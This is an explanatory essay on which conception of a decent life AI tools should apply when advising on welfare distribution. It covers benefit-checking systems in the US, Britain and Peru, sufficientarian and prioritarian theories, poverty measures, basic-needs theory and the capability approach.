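# Whose conception of a decent life should AI systems use when advising on distribution

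## What having enough means, and where that judgement enters an AI system

Many governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help distribute money, services and other benefits. Some systems score or rank people who claim benefits. Others are language models, such as Claude or GPT, which learn from text and answer questions in words. Officials, researchers and citizens ask them how a state should spend its money. Both kinds of system give advice on distribution, meaning a recommendation, score or ranking about who should receive benefits and how much. Such advice needs a standard of what counts as enough. Reasonable people hold conflicting views of what a decent life requires (value pluralism), so the standard is open to dispute before any system applies it.

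Suppose a caseworker can award one hardship payment of £15 a week, and the caseworker's software must put one of two claimants, Ann or Ben, first. Ann has an income of £95 a week and is in good health. Ben has £110 a week, but he uses a wheelchair and spends £30 of it on taxis and extra heating.

It cannot do so from these facts alone. It needs a currency, which is whatever the standard measures. The main candidates besides income are basic needs (what a person must have to avoid serious harm), capabilities (real opportunities to live in certain ways) and subjective wellbeing (people's own ratings of their lives). Ann is worse off if the currency is income, but Ben is worse off if it is what each has left after the costs of disability, which is £80 for Ben and £95 for Ann. The software also needs a threshold, the level of the currency at which a person counts as having enough. If the currency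 is income, only Ann has a claim at a threshold of £100, both do at £120, and neither does at £90.

If both fall short, deciding who comes first requires a rule for comparing shortfalls. With the threshold at £120, the payment would lift Ben above it but leave Ann £10 below, so a rule based on how many people still lack enough puts Ben first. A rule based on the size of each person's shortfall puts Ann first, because she is £25 short and he is £10 short. If a designer leaves any of this unspecified, a default in the data or the code will determine the result.

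A system's freedom to make this judgement depends on its role. Welfare administration involves deciding who qualifies for public benefits, how much they get and whose claims to check. A legislature or ministry has normally fixed the currency and the threshold for these decisions before any software is used. The rules contain an income limit, a scale of rates and perhaps a list of costs that a claimant may deduct. If they make no allowance for Ben's taxis, a tool that quietly adds one has misapplied them, however sympathetic the result. A language model has a different task when an adviser asks it whether the income limit is too low, or whether the rules should recognise the costs of disability. These questions are about what the rules should be, which no statute settles. The model has to draw on some standard, or else set out which standards lead to which answers.

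### What the tools do in late 2026

America's Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, is a good example of AI in the administrative role. It has roughly 36 million recipients, according to Suzanne Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* in Newsweek. Congress has given the states that run the programme a strong reason to look for mistakes. The federal government used to pay the full cost of benefits, but under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax and spending law, most states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of it. The national error rate in the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62 per cent. On that year's figures, 35 states could have to pay, according to the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

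Michigan responded with MiCARA, an assistant that combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies before a worker approves a case. It did 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, a little under nine dollars a review. State officials have not disclosed how often it wrongly flags a case. Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS that gives each potential error a risk score, so that staff can start with the most likely mistakes. SAS says the system helped caseworkers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months, and the state says it has caused no wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same product for nearly $900,000, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning. These results come from the agencies and the vendor, and Marketplace's *States are betting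 on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes the systems as untested.

States are also using AI elsewhere in the safety net. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) mentions chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and a New Hampshire project that uses Google's Gemini to make it simpler to start an unemployment claim. Stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks begin in 2027, and states are using AI for some of the extra labour.

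In Great Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) administers pensions and benefits for around 23 million people. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* records welfare spending of £309.5 billion in 2025–26. DWP's main working-age benefit is Universal Credit. Since 2022 the department has rapidly expanded Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether existing claims are correct. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect millions of claimants to have their claims reviewed this way in the coming years.

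The DWP is now testing an AI model that picks claims for these reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), published on 19 November. The department says staff will make all decisions, but researchers have warned that the selection could disadvantage some claimants. On 9 October, a member of Parliament had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That reply is compatible with the test, because a case review checks accuracy, and a model can pick claims for staff to review without itself referring anyone to fraud investigators.

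Since 2021, the department has used a model to screen requests for Universal Credit advances, the repayable sums that tide people over until their first regular payment. Trendall found in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) that its record is modest. Over three years it identified around 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then rejected, which saved less than £5 million, while the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. The department's own fairness analysis showed that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals, although staff rejected their referred requests at the same rate as those of UK nationals. It was also more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, and those referrals were less likely to be correct. The department plans to retrain the model.

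Most such tools, then, check claims and do not choose the standard for when a household has too little to live on. Arkansas came closer to handing that choice to software when it used an algorithm to determine how much home care people on Medicaid would receive. Thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios that officials had not projected the size of the cuts, and that for more than a year and a half nobody on the staff could explain how the algorithm worked. Setting weekly hours means deciding how much care is enough, and by De Liban's account, which is not a neutral one, the officials responsible for that decision did not know how they had reached it.

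### How a prediction target gives a standard its content

A system that only checks claims can still change what a standard means in practice because of how such systems work. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reduces them to a simple structure. An office has to make a yes-or-no decision, D, about each person. It has recorded characteristics, x, but cares about an outcome, Y, that it cannot observe in time. It therefore trains a model on past cases in which it knows both x and Y, and the model produces a prediction, ŷ, for each new case. A decision rule then sets D = 1 if ŷ is greater than a cut-off τ, and D = 0 otherwise.

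The target Y works as a currency, because the system can sort people only by what it predicts. The cut-off τ is the score above which an office acts. It may be unrelated to a threshold of sufficiency, the level at which a person has enough, though the two are easy to confuse. A manager may set the cut-off by the number of files the staff can read in a week. If the office hires more people, the cut-off can fall even though nobody's needs have changed.

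Baumann recounts a well-known case from American health care in which choosing the wrong target harmed patients. Hospitals wanted to find patients with high needs and offer them extra support, and the designers of a widely used algorithm took the cost of past care as a proxy for need. When one group of patients receives less care for the same illness, its costs are lower, so a model that predicts cost will rank its members as less needy. The algorithm favoured white patients over Black patients, and fewer Black patients received the support they needed, even though the official aim was still to help those in greatest need.

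In SNAP the target is payment error. The official rate covers overpayments and underpayments, most of them unintentional, to households in the programme. It leaves out wrongful refusals, as States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) points out, citing Brookings. Suppose an office overpays one family by $40 and turns away another that qualifies for $400. Only the $40 raises the rate, so a model trained on past payment errors will get better at finding mistakes like the first but not the second. Officials measure wrongful denials separately, but the new charge to the states depends on the payment error rate. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the charge, says in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* that a programme can be technically accurate and still fail to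 reach the people who need it. No published evidence shows that the Michigan or Nevada tools have caused an eligible family to lose benefits. The concern is about what agencies reward, and it would remain even if a tool met its target perfectly.

The input data matter as much as the target. An income standard, for example, has to specify a period. Someone who earns nothing in March and a double wage in April is destitute for a month if income is counted monthly, but comfortable if it is averaged over both months. In 2013 Michigan automated its review of unemployment claims with a system called MiDAS, which changed the period without any change in the law. MiDAS averaged a person's income instead of looking at individual pay cheques, and treated any discrepancy between the computed figure and the declared one as fraud, however small. It accused around 40,000 people in two years. When the state's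 auditor reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, 93 per cent involved no fraud.

In Peru, an algorithm estimates how poor a household is, and the estimate governs access to social support. The household targeting system, SISFOH, combines administrative records with data from home visits. According to IJNet's *Uncovering algorithmic harm in Peru's pension program*, journalists who investigated the system found that it often misses extreme poverty in cities and does not account for isolation and frailty in old age. Isolation is a deprivation on several accounts of a decent life, but a system with no data on isolation applies a standard that leaves it out.

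Such gaps can also last. Cordella and Gualdi's *AI public value creation* uses the term "algorithmic public value lock-in" for what happens when one definition of value, which could easily have been different, is built into technical infrastructure that is difficult to change. The idea comes from their detailed study of SISFOH. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarises that study and recommends that such systems stay open to revision and democratic challenge. A study of one country's system cannot show how common lock-in is. But the mechanism is plausible wherever an agency's forms, databases and contracts all assume the same definition, because a minister who wants to count isolation must then first pay somebody to collect the data.

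### Sufficiency, equality and priority

The discussion so far has assumed that a decent standard includes a line above which people have enough. Philosophers who defend that idea, called sufficientarians, start from Harry Frankfurt's *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), which argues that economic equality has no moral importance in itself. According to Frankfurt, we are troubled when we compare rich and poor because the poor have too little, but we mistake this for an objection to their having less. If everyone had enough, he argued, it would not matter morally that some had more. He added that preoccupation with what others have distracts people from working out what they themselves need.

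One of Frankfurt's examples shows why a threshold can matter. Ten people each need at least five units of some resource to survive, and there are 40 units. Dividing the units equally gives everyone four, and all ten die, while giving five units each to eight people can save those eight.

Paula Casal, in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), separated two claims within this doctrine. The positive thesis holds that it is important that people live above some threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis holds that inequality between people above the threshold does not matter. Casal recommends, roughly, accepting the positive thesis and rejecting the negative one. Egalitarians can also agree that destitution is especially bad, so it is the negative thesis that distinguishes sufficientarians from them, and it attracts most of the criticism.

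Suppose that 100 is enough, and that one person has 110 and another has 300. An egalitarian thinks the gap is bad in itself, which implies that if the richer person lost 190 and nobody gained, the outcome would be better in one respect. Derek Parfit discussed this problem in *Equality or Priority?* (1995) as the levelling down objection. He described an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian sees nothing good in the loss, but would rather give a spare unit to the person at 110 than to the person at 300. A sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis sees no reason of distributive justice to favour either person.

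Roger Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, defended that indifference with a case set in Beverly Hills, where someone can give fine wine either to a group of rich people or to a group of even richer people. The priority view implies that the merely rich have a stronger claim on the wine, which Crisp found absurd. He argued that our concern for the worse off is really compassion, which no longer applies once people are doing well enough. He therefore proposed that nobody above the threshold has priority over anyone else above it, and that benefits to people below it take absolute priority over benefits to people above it, unless the benefits are trivial. Among people below the threshold, a benefit counts for more the worse off the recipient is, the more people receive it and the larger it is.

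The negative thesis looks more plausible when applied to wine for millionaires than when applied to taxation. A state that has lifted everyone over the threshold still has to pay for roads and courts, and it can do so through a progressive tax or through a flat charge that takes the same sum from a cleaner as from a banker. If either would leave everyone with enough, then on the negative thesis fairness gives no reason to prefer the progressive tax. Casal objects that distributive questions like this do not disappear at the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of people to whom the problem applies, but it also puts many fairly comfortable people below the line, where they compete with the destitute for urgent attention.

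Liam Shields proposed a solution in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012) and later in the book *Just Enough* (2016). He keeps the positive thesis and replaces the negative one with a shift thesis, which holds that when a person reaches the threshold, there is an abrupt change in how fast our reasons to give that person further benefits weaken. Each view can be drawn as a curve showing the moral weight of one more unit against how much a person already has. The prioritarian curve slopes smoothly downwards throughout. Crisp's drops at the threshold and is flat from there on. Shields's has a kink at the threshold and may keep falling beyond it, which leaves room for an argument in favour of the progressive tax.

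This is probably the most defensible form of sufficientarianism, but it is much closer to the priority view. The remaining difference depends on whether anything really changes at the supposed kink.

### Whether any threshold is arbitrary

Critics have long suspected that any threshold for "good enough" is arbitrary. Richard Arneson's *Distributive Ethics and Basic Capability Equality* (2006) makes this objection. People at 99 and 101 lead almost identical lives, yet a threshold of 100 puts them in different moral categories. If those below the line have absolute priority, a small gain for the person at 99 outweighs a very large one for the person at 101. Crisp's exception for trivial benefits reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a benefit can be small without being trivial.

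Sufficientarians have several replies, one of which is to say what the line marks. For Frankfurt, a person has enough money when he is content, or could reasonably be content, with what he has, meaning that he has no active interest in getting more. For Crisp, the threshold is the point at which an impartial and sympathetic observer would cease to feel compassion, and he suggested that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for anyone. Both criteria put the line far above what a benefits office would recognise as a poverty threshold, while a needs-based criterion puts it much lower. The complaint therefore survives in a changed form, because there are reasons for drawing a line, but different reasons support drawing it in different places.

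Robert Huseby's *Sufficiency: Restated and Defended* (2010) responds to part of this by using two thresholds, a lower one for basic needs and a higher one for contentment. Welfare systems do something similar when they separate emergency payments from ordinary benefits. Another reply is that a vague boundary can still be real. No single day turns a child into an adult, but children and adults differ, and a voting law has to name an age. By the same reasoning, a legislature may pick 100 from a defensible range of 90 to 110, but it cannot reasonably treat the exact figure as a moral discovery and let everything depend on it.

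The objection is therefore serious for a rule under which a person's claim changes completely at the line, but much less so for one under which claims fade as people approach it. Whether claims fade this way in an AI system depends on how the system compares shortfalls.

### Comparing shortfalls

Economists have a standard formula for the purpose, from *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures* (1984) by James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke. Let z be the threshold, yᵢ the amount that person i has, and N the number of people in the population. The measure is

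P(α) = (1/N) × Σ ((z − yᵢ) / z)^α

where the sum runs over everyone below the threshold. The fraction inside the brackets is a person's shortfall as a share of the threshold. The exponent α sets how much the depth of a shortfall matters. When α is 0, each person below the line adds 1, whatever the depth, and the measure is the share of people who lack enough. When α is 1, it is the average proportional shortfall, with people above the line counted as zero. When α is 2, each shortfall is squared, so deep ones weigh disproportionately.

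Suppose the threshold is 100, three people have 95, 90 and 40, and there are 15 units to give away. One plan gives 5 to the person at 95 and 10 to the person at 90, which brings both to the threshold. Another gives all 15 to the person at 40.

| Plan | Levels afterwards | P(0), share below threshold | P(1), average shortfall | P(2), squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 95, 90, 40 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.124 |
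| Lift the people at 95 and 90 | 100, 100, 40 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| Help the person at 40 | 95, 90, 55 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.072 |

If we count the people below the line, the plan that lifts two people over it is better, and helping the person at 40 achieves nothing. The total shortfall falls from 75 to 60 under both plans, so the average shortfall gives no reason to choose between them. Under the squared measure, helping the person at 40 is clearly better, because one unit cuts that person's shortfall from 60 to 59 and reduces the square by 119. The same unit cuts the shortfall of the person at 95 from 5 to 4, which reduces the square by only 9.

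Trying only to reduce the number of people below the threshold can leave the poorest person worse off than doing nothing. Suppose the office had only 10 new units but could also cut existing payments. By taking 5 from the person at 40, it could bring both of the others to 100. The share below the threshold would again fall to a third, and the total shortfall would be 65, the same as if the poorest person had received all 10 units. The squared measure would rise to 0.141, above its level before the office spent anything. Amartya Sen criticised the older measures on this ground in *Poverty: An Ordinal Approach to Measurement* (1976), because neither the headcount nor the average gap rises when income is transferred from a very poor person to a less poor one who stays below the line.

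The squared measure does register it, because it is sensitive to inequality among those who lack enough. About half of the initial 0.124 comes from the average shortfall and half from the spread between the three people. Inequality above the threshold has no effect, since anyone with more than z drops out of the sum. The formula therefore applies the negative thesis above the threshold and something close to Crisp's weighting below it. A higher exponent strengthens that weighting, and in the limit only the person with the deepest shortfall counts.

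The squared measure is still not correct for every purpose. In Frankfurt's example, four units are worth no more than none, so the sensible aim is to get as many people as possible to five. Counting the people below the threshold suits goods of that kind, such as a full course of medicine or the deposit on a flat, but not food or heating, where a bit more always helps. The formula also assumes a scale with a true zero and equal steps. Income has both, but it is far from clear that a list of capabilities or a 0-to-10 rating of one's life does.

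The exponent also bears on the charge of arbitrariness. Suppose the legislature lowers the threshold from 100 to 99. This removes a person at 99 from the headcount entirely. On the squared measure, that person had contributed only one ten-thousandth of what a person with nothing contributes, so very little changes. Larger changes to the threshold still have consequences. At a threshold of 100, the squared measure gives a small benefit to a person at 40 twelve times the weight of the same benefit to a person at 95. At a threshold of 120, the ratio is only 3.2. Under this rule, raising the threshold counts more people as poor but weakens the relative claim of the poorest.

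Agencies face a version of the same choice when they decide which mistakes an AI tool should look for. According to States Newsroom, David Knezek, the chief operating officer of Michigan's health department, told state senators that the largest number of SNAP errors comes from households of one or two people, while the largest errors in dollars come from bigger households. A model that minimises the number of errors will therefore send reviewers mainly to the smaller households, while one that minimises dollars will send them to the bigger ones. These two aims correspond to exponents of 0 and 1, and whoever configures the tool decides which households have to answer extra questions.

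## Basic needs and capabilities as standards

Those calculations measured every shortfall in units of income or payment error. Income is easy to count, but the same sum helps some people more than others, as Ben's taxi fares show. Two groups of theories therefore focus on what income is for, one starting from basic needs and the other from capabilities.

### Basic needs according to Doyal and Gough

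Much of the modern debate about needs goes back to Len Doyal and Ian Gough's *A Theory of Human Need* (1991). They define the serious harm caused by unmet needs as fundamental disablement in pursuing one's own vision of a good life, whatever that vision is. Gough explains in *Lists and thresholds* that anxiety and unhappiness are not enough to count as serious harm. Because people pursue their goals among other people, he also describes serious harm as an obstacle to taking part in the life of one's society.

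Doyal and Gough identify physical health and autonomy as the two basic needs, because nobody can take part in society without a functioning body and the ability to choose. Autonomy means the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. It depends on people's mental health, their understanding of the surrounding culture, and their opportunities for activities that matter in every society, such as work and raising children. Doyal and Gough also describe a higher level, critical autonomy, at which people can question their culture's rules and work to change them, and which requires political freedom.

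Health and autonomy are too abstract to guide a benefits office, so the theory adds eleven intermediate needs. Six mainly serve health: nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, a safe workplace, a safe physical environment, safe birth control and childbearing, and appropriate health care. The other five mainly serve autonomy: a secure childhood, significant close relationships, physical security, economic security and appropriate education. An item belongs on the list only if it contributes to health or autonomy in every culture. The list omits sexual relationships because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them.

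Societies meet these needs with different goods and services, which Gough calls satisfiers, such as rice or bread for calories and a brick house or a felt tent for shelter from the cold. But having far more than enough to meet one need does not make up for having too little to meet another. More education does not help someone who is starving, as Gough (2014) points out in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*.

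Doyal and Gough set the threshold for each intermediate need at the point where meeting it further stops improving health or autonomy. For health and autonomy themselves, their standard is the best that any society has achieved. In the late 1980s they took Sweden as the model, with Costa Rica and Sri Lanka as more attainable models for middle-income and poor countries. These standards are therefore far above bare survival.

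### How experts turn needs into a sum of money

Benefits mostly come as money, so somebody has to put a price on the satisfiers. In an expert budget standard, specialists list what a household of a given type requires, decide on quantities and quality, and look up prices. They spread the cost of durable goods over the time they last. The weekly budget is

B = Σ (qₖ × pₖ) / Lₖ

where qₖ is the quantity of item k, pₖ its price and Lₖ the number of weeks it lasts. A £260 fridge that lasts ten years adds 50p a week. If the experts assume that it lasts five years, it adds £1.

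Seebohm Rowntree used an early version of this method in his 1899 survey of the English city of York. He priced a very plain diet that met estimated calorie and protein requirements, then added rent, clothing and fuel. A couple with three children needed 21 shillings and 8 pence a week, including 12 shillings and 9 pence for food. The budget did not cover a newspaper or a bus fare. By the time Rowntree surveyed York again in 1936, his view of what a household needs had expanded beyond physical requirements to include a newspaper and a radio.

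SNAP's maximum benefit is also based on an expert budget, the Thrifty Food Plan. The US Department of Agriculture uses a mathematical model to select a basket of foods that meets dietary guidelines at limited cost and stays fairly close to what people eat. When the department revised the plan in 2021, it stopped holding the cost constant apart from inflation, and the cost rose by 21 per cent. The tools in Michigan and Nevada check payments against amounts derived from this budget, so they apply its assumptions about diets and prices even though those assumptions are not in the tools themselves.

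HealthKnowledge's *Concepts of Need and Social Justice*, a guide to public health, says that needs defined by experts are not absolute and that different experts may set different standards. Britain's Minimum Income Standard addresses this by having groups of ordinary people decide what the budget includes.

### Whether needs are objective

Gough argues that claims about needs are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. Diabetics need insulin even if they have never heard of it. A preference for Bowie over the Beatles, by contrast, depends entirely on a person's attitudes. Cultures explain tuberculosis in different ways, but it disables people in all of them. Even severe depression has the same core symptoms, such as hopelessness and lack of energy, in cultures that interpret it in incompatible ways.

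Internet access is a harder case. Hardly anyone needed it when Doyal and Gough published their book. Universal Credit claimants in Britain now normally apply and manage their claims online, so a jobseeker without a connection may go without income. Someone who can deal with officials, employers and shops face to face might lose very little without it. Capability theorists recognise this pattern too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen often cites Adam Smith's observation that a country's wealth and customs affect which goods count as necessities.

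Needs theory can accommodate the case by treating economic security as the universal need and internet access as the local means of meeting it. "This claimant needs internet access" is still a factual claim, which an official can test by checking whether she could apply in another way and what would happen if she did not apply. But the facts do not determine how much access is enough, because someone has to decide how much difficulty counts as serious harm. A library computer with a one-hour limit, for example, would let her submit a claim, though perhaps not search for work every day.

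The case also shows that a government can create a need by moving a service online. Doyal and Gough argue that a society that imposes duties on people must ensure they have the means to perform them, since it is inconsistent to demand something of people while leaving them unable to do it. A state that requires claimants to report their job searches online therefore owes them a usable connection, whether or not an expert has put one in the budget.

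Critics have attacked the theory for being both too broad and too narrow. The development scholar Des Gasper, whose criticism Gough accepts as "well taken", objected that a definition based on avoiding harm cannot support demands as large as critical autonomy or optimal health care. He also thought the list leaves out too much of life, including sex and religion. Kate Soper, reviewing the book in New Left Review, praised it for giving empirical criteria for meeting basic needs as well as stating them, but elsewhere she called the list somewhat puritanical.

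The claim that basic needs are objective is convincing for health and autonomy, and for the causal link between insulin and survival. It is much weaker for thresholds, which set how fully a need must be met, and for the choice among satisfiers, the particular goods and services that meet a need. An AI system that applies a needs standard can treat a diabetic's need for insulin as a fact, but to treat internet access as a necessity it requires a list of necessities that states when and where it applies and which author is responsible for it.

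### Equal incomes and unequal capabilities

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) used disability to show what is wrong with distributing income to maximise total utility (satisfaction or happiness). Suppose an official has £100 to divide between two people. One gets utility equal to the square root of his income. The other is disabled and gets half as much utility from the same income. Total utility is highest when the disabled person receives £20 and the other receives £80, because the person who is already better off gets more utility from the same money. An official who wanted to give them equal utility would give the disabled person £80 and the other £20.

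Sen limited this argument to cases where the disabled person both has less utility and gains less from an extra pound, which is true of some disabled people but not others. He did not recommend equal utility either, since a person may be cheerful despite severe deprivation. Equal incomes would not solve the problem, because they ignore the disability. He proposed looking instead at what goods enable people to do.

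Amartya Sen's capability approach has three main terms. A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished or visiting friends. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. Conversion factors determine how much capability a person gets from a given resource. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) distinguishes personal factors such as metabolism or reading skills, social factors such as discrimination, and environmental factors such as climate.

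If Ann's income rises to £110 a week, the same as Ben's, their capabilities will still differ. Ann can take a bus to see her friends. Ben cannot board it in his wheelchair, so he has to pay for a taxi, and in icy weather he may not be able to leave home at all. In Ben's case the conversion factors are his impairment, the bus company's failure to fit ramps, and the ice.

Defenders of measuring income and other resources can reasonably reply that the state could pay disabled people more and still measure resources, a reply Lundgard (2020) discusses in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*. Deducting Ben's £30 of extra costs from his income, for example, captures much of his disadvantage. This works when money can remove the obstacle, but extra money for Ben does nothing about a station without a ramp or an employer who will not hire wheelchair users. A capability standard also allows more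 remedies, because the city could either give Ben money for taxis or put ramps on the buses, and the ramps would help other passengers too.

### Nussbaum's list and the person who fasts

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned this way of comparing lives into a standard of justice. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, begins with the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and asks which capabilities it requires. Her list has ten:

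- life
- bodily health, including nourishment and shelter
- bodily integrity, such as freedom from violence
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions, including attachments to people and things
- practical reason, or the ability to reflect critically on how to live
- affiliation with other people
- relations with other species and the natural world
- play
- control over one's environment, both political and material.

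For Nussbaum, a society that leaves any citizen below the threshold on any of the central capabilities falls short of full justice, however rich it is. More of one capability does not compensate for too little of another. Her list is deliberately general so that each society can specify it. Sen has declined to endorse any fixed list. Gough complains that Nussbaum says little about where the thresholds lie. A benefits agency that adopted her standard would have to set almost all of them itself. Gough also finds it incredible that living in a fruitful relationship with nature should rank equally with bodily integrity.

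A standard example in this literature compares a person who fasts with a person who starves. Both go without food, so they score the same on a measure of nourishment. But the person who fasts could eat and chooses not to, perhaps for religious reasons, and so has the capability to be well nourished.

If the starving person is penniless, income also separates them from the person who fasts, so the example does not yet distinguish capabilities from resources. Adding a third person, who has money for food but is too ill to shop or cook and has nobody to help, makes the difference clear. A measure of income would group this person with the one who fasts, and a measure of nourishment would group all three together. Only a capability measure identifies the two people who cannot eat properly. Gough acknowledges that his own theory underplays the distinction between achieving something and being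 able to achieve it, although its inclusion of autonomy gives some weight to choice.

### Counting deprivations

Combining several deprivations into one measure requires a rule. Sabina Alkire and James Foster proposed one in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011). The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme and a research centre at Oxford University publish for developing countries, uses their method. The index has ten indicators grouped into three dimensions, and each dimension carries a third of the total weight.

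| Dimension | Indicators | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition, child mortality | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling, school attendance | 1/6 |
| Living standards | Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing, assets | 1/18 |

Each indicator has its own cut-off. A household counts as deprived in years of schooling, for example, if no member old enough to have completed six years of school has done so. The household's score is the sum of the weights of its deprivations, and everyone in it counts as poor if the score is at least one third.

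Suppose nobody in a household has six years of schooling, and the household cooks with wood, has no electricity and lives on a dirt floor. Its score is 1/6 + 3/18 = 6/18, or exactly one third, which is just enough for its members to count as poor. If the village gets electricity, the score falls to 5/18, or about 0.28, and they no longer count as poor, even if nothing else in their lives changes. A programmer who shortened the weights to 0.166 and 0.055 would get 0.331 for the original household and wrongly classify its members as not poor.

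The index multiplies the share of people who are poor, H, by the average score among the poor, A. Suppose a village has four households of equal size with scores of 12/18, 6/18, 3/18 and 0. Two of the four are poor, so H is 0.5. Their average score is 9/18, so A is also 0.5 and the index is 0.25. Multiplying by A makes the index fall whenever a poor household loses one of its deprivations, even if the household remains poor. This corrects a fault of the simple headcount, which falls only when people stop being poor.

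The index still favours helping people near the poverty line. Suppose that both poor households lack electricity and there is money to connect only one. Connecting the worse-off household lowers its score to 11/18 and the index to 0.236. Connecting the household at 6/18 lifts it out of poverty and lowers the index to 0.167, which is six times the reduction. An AI system told to minimise the index would therefore always connect the less deprived household, which is a good reason not to use a measure of national poverty as a rule for allocating help.

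The method only partly reflects the view that meeting one need cannot make up for failing to meet another. Because each indicator has its own cut-off, ten years of schooling cannot offset dirty water. But a household with five of the six living-standard deprivations and no others scores 5/18 and does not count as poor, even if it lacks both safe water and a toilet. Under Nussbaum's standard, doing well on the rest of the list would not excuse a shortfall in health.

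### What each standard demands of the data

The index draws on the capability approach, but its indicators record functionings, such as attending school, and resources, such as owning a refrigerator. This is largely because a standard that covers more of people's lives requires more data, and agencies hold little of the data a capability standard would need.

| Standard | What a system has to know | What an agency's records usually show |
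|---|---|---|
| Expert budget | Household type, local prices, special costs | Household type and income, and the special costs that people report |
| Basic needs | Health, housing, security and relationships, plus local satisfiers | Fragments, in the files of separate agencies |
| Multidimensional poverty | Ten deprivations in the same household | Some of the ten, with surveys supplying the rest |
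| Capabilities | Every option open to a person, including those not taken | What the person did or received |

A record of what somebody did does not show what other options they had. If a man has not applied for a benefit, he may not want it or he may be unable to complete the form, and the database contains the same blank in both cases. More records of the same kind will not help, because a model trained on them learns to predict outcomes, not the options people had. The American hospital algorithm had a similar flaw because it used low costs as a sign of low need.

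Surveys can measure capability more closely by asking people why they lack something. Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley's *Poor Britain* (1985) separated people who lacked an item because they could not afford it from people who did not want it. A benefits form could ask the same question about heating or visits to friends. The answers would still be imperfect evidence of capability, since people who have been poor for years may say they do not want what they cannot have. The questions are also intrusive, and a claimant has a stake in how the agency interprets the answers.

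### Capabilities in formal models and machine learning

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, express the approach in mathematics that AI developers can follow. A person has resources x and characteristics c and lives under social conditions s. A way of using the resources, f, produces a bundle of functionings

b = f(x; s, c)

A person's freedom, Q, is the set of all bundles within their reach. A function, r, rates each bundle on the basic capabilities, such as Nussbaum's ten, and a vector, θ, contains the minimum rating for each capability. The person's real freedom, Q*, is the set of bundles in Q that meet every minimum. London and Heidari argue that everyone is entitled to have at least one such bundle within reach.

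Ben's case shows why the minimums have to be met together. Suppose the relevant capabilities are health and affiliation, each with a minimum of 4 out of 10. On £110 a week, Ben can heat his home properly and stay in, which rates 6 for health and 2 for affiliation, or take taxis and live in the cold, which rates 3 and 6. If an assessor asked separately whether he could afford heating and whether he could afford to go out, the answer would be yes both times. Yet neither bundle meets both minimums, so his Q* is empty. If the £15 hardship payment lets him do some of each and reach 5 on both, it gives him a real freedom he did not have.

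The model sets two conditions for an AI system's effect on a person to be permissible. The system must not empty Q*, and it must not make the person's best available lives worse by that person's own values. A tool that wrongly stopped Ben's payment would breach the first condition. This condition is weak by itself because a system could remove nearly all of someone's acceptable options and still meet it, as long as one is left. The second condition is stronger, but applying it requires knowing what the person values, and benefits offices seldom know this.

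The thresholds are the same whatever a person's society or wealth, but they vary with personal characteristics, because some people with profound disabilities could never reach the usual minimum for certain capabilities. An agency that applied this adjustment carelessly could lower the standard for exactly the people who are most expensive to support. London and Heidari offer the model as a common language for ethicists and engineers, and do not intend developers to automate it.

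Lundgard explains why engineers rarely choose capabilities. An algorithm can rank people most easily by a single number, and resources can be measured with one. Capabilities are plural, so one person may be ahead of another in health but behind in education, with no definite order between them. But a single number can hide the problem the system is supposed to solve. For example, a hiring platform might give disabled and non-disabled applicants the same number of online job tests. If the tests don't work with screen readers, the software that reads a page aloud, blind applicants still don't have an equal opportunity.

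Lundgard's alternative is a five-step process:

1. The people whom a system affects choose the relevant capabilities.
2. They choose indicators for each one.
3. Developers may convert the indicators to a scale from 0 to 1.
4. They combine the results, for instance by averaging.
5. They redesign the system until everyone reaches a baseline, and then raise the baseline.

Averaging scores across capabilities can hide a serious deprivation. A person with 0.9 for health and 0.1 for education gets the same 0.5 as a person with 0.5 for both, even if any score below 0.3 counts as a serious deprivation. Applying a cut-off to each capability before combining them, as Alkire and Foster do, would prevent this. Lundgard acknowledges other limits, including the cost of the process and the risk that participation becomes a formality.

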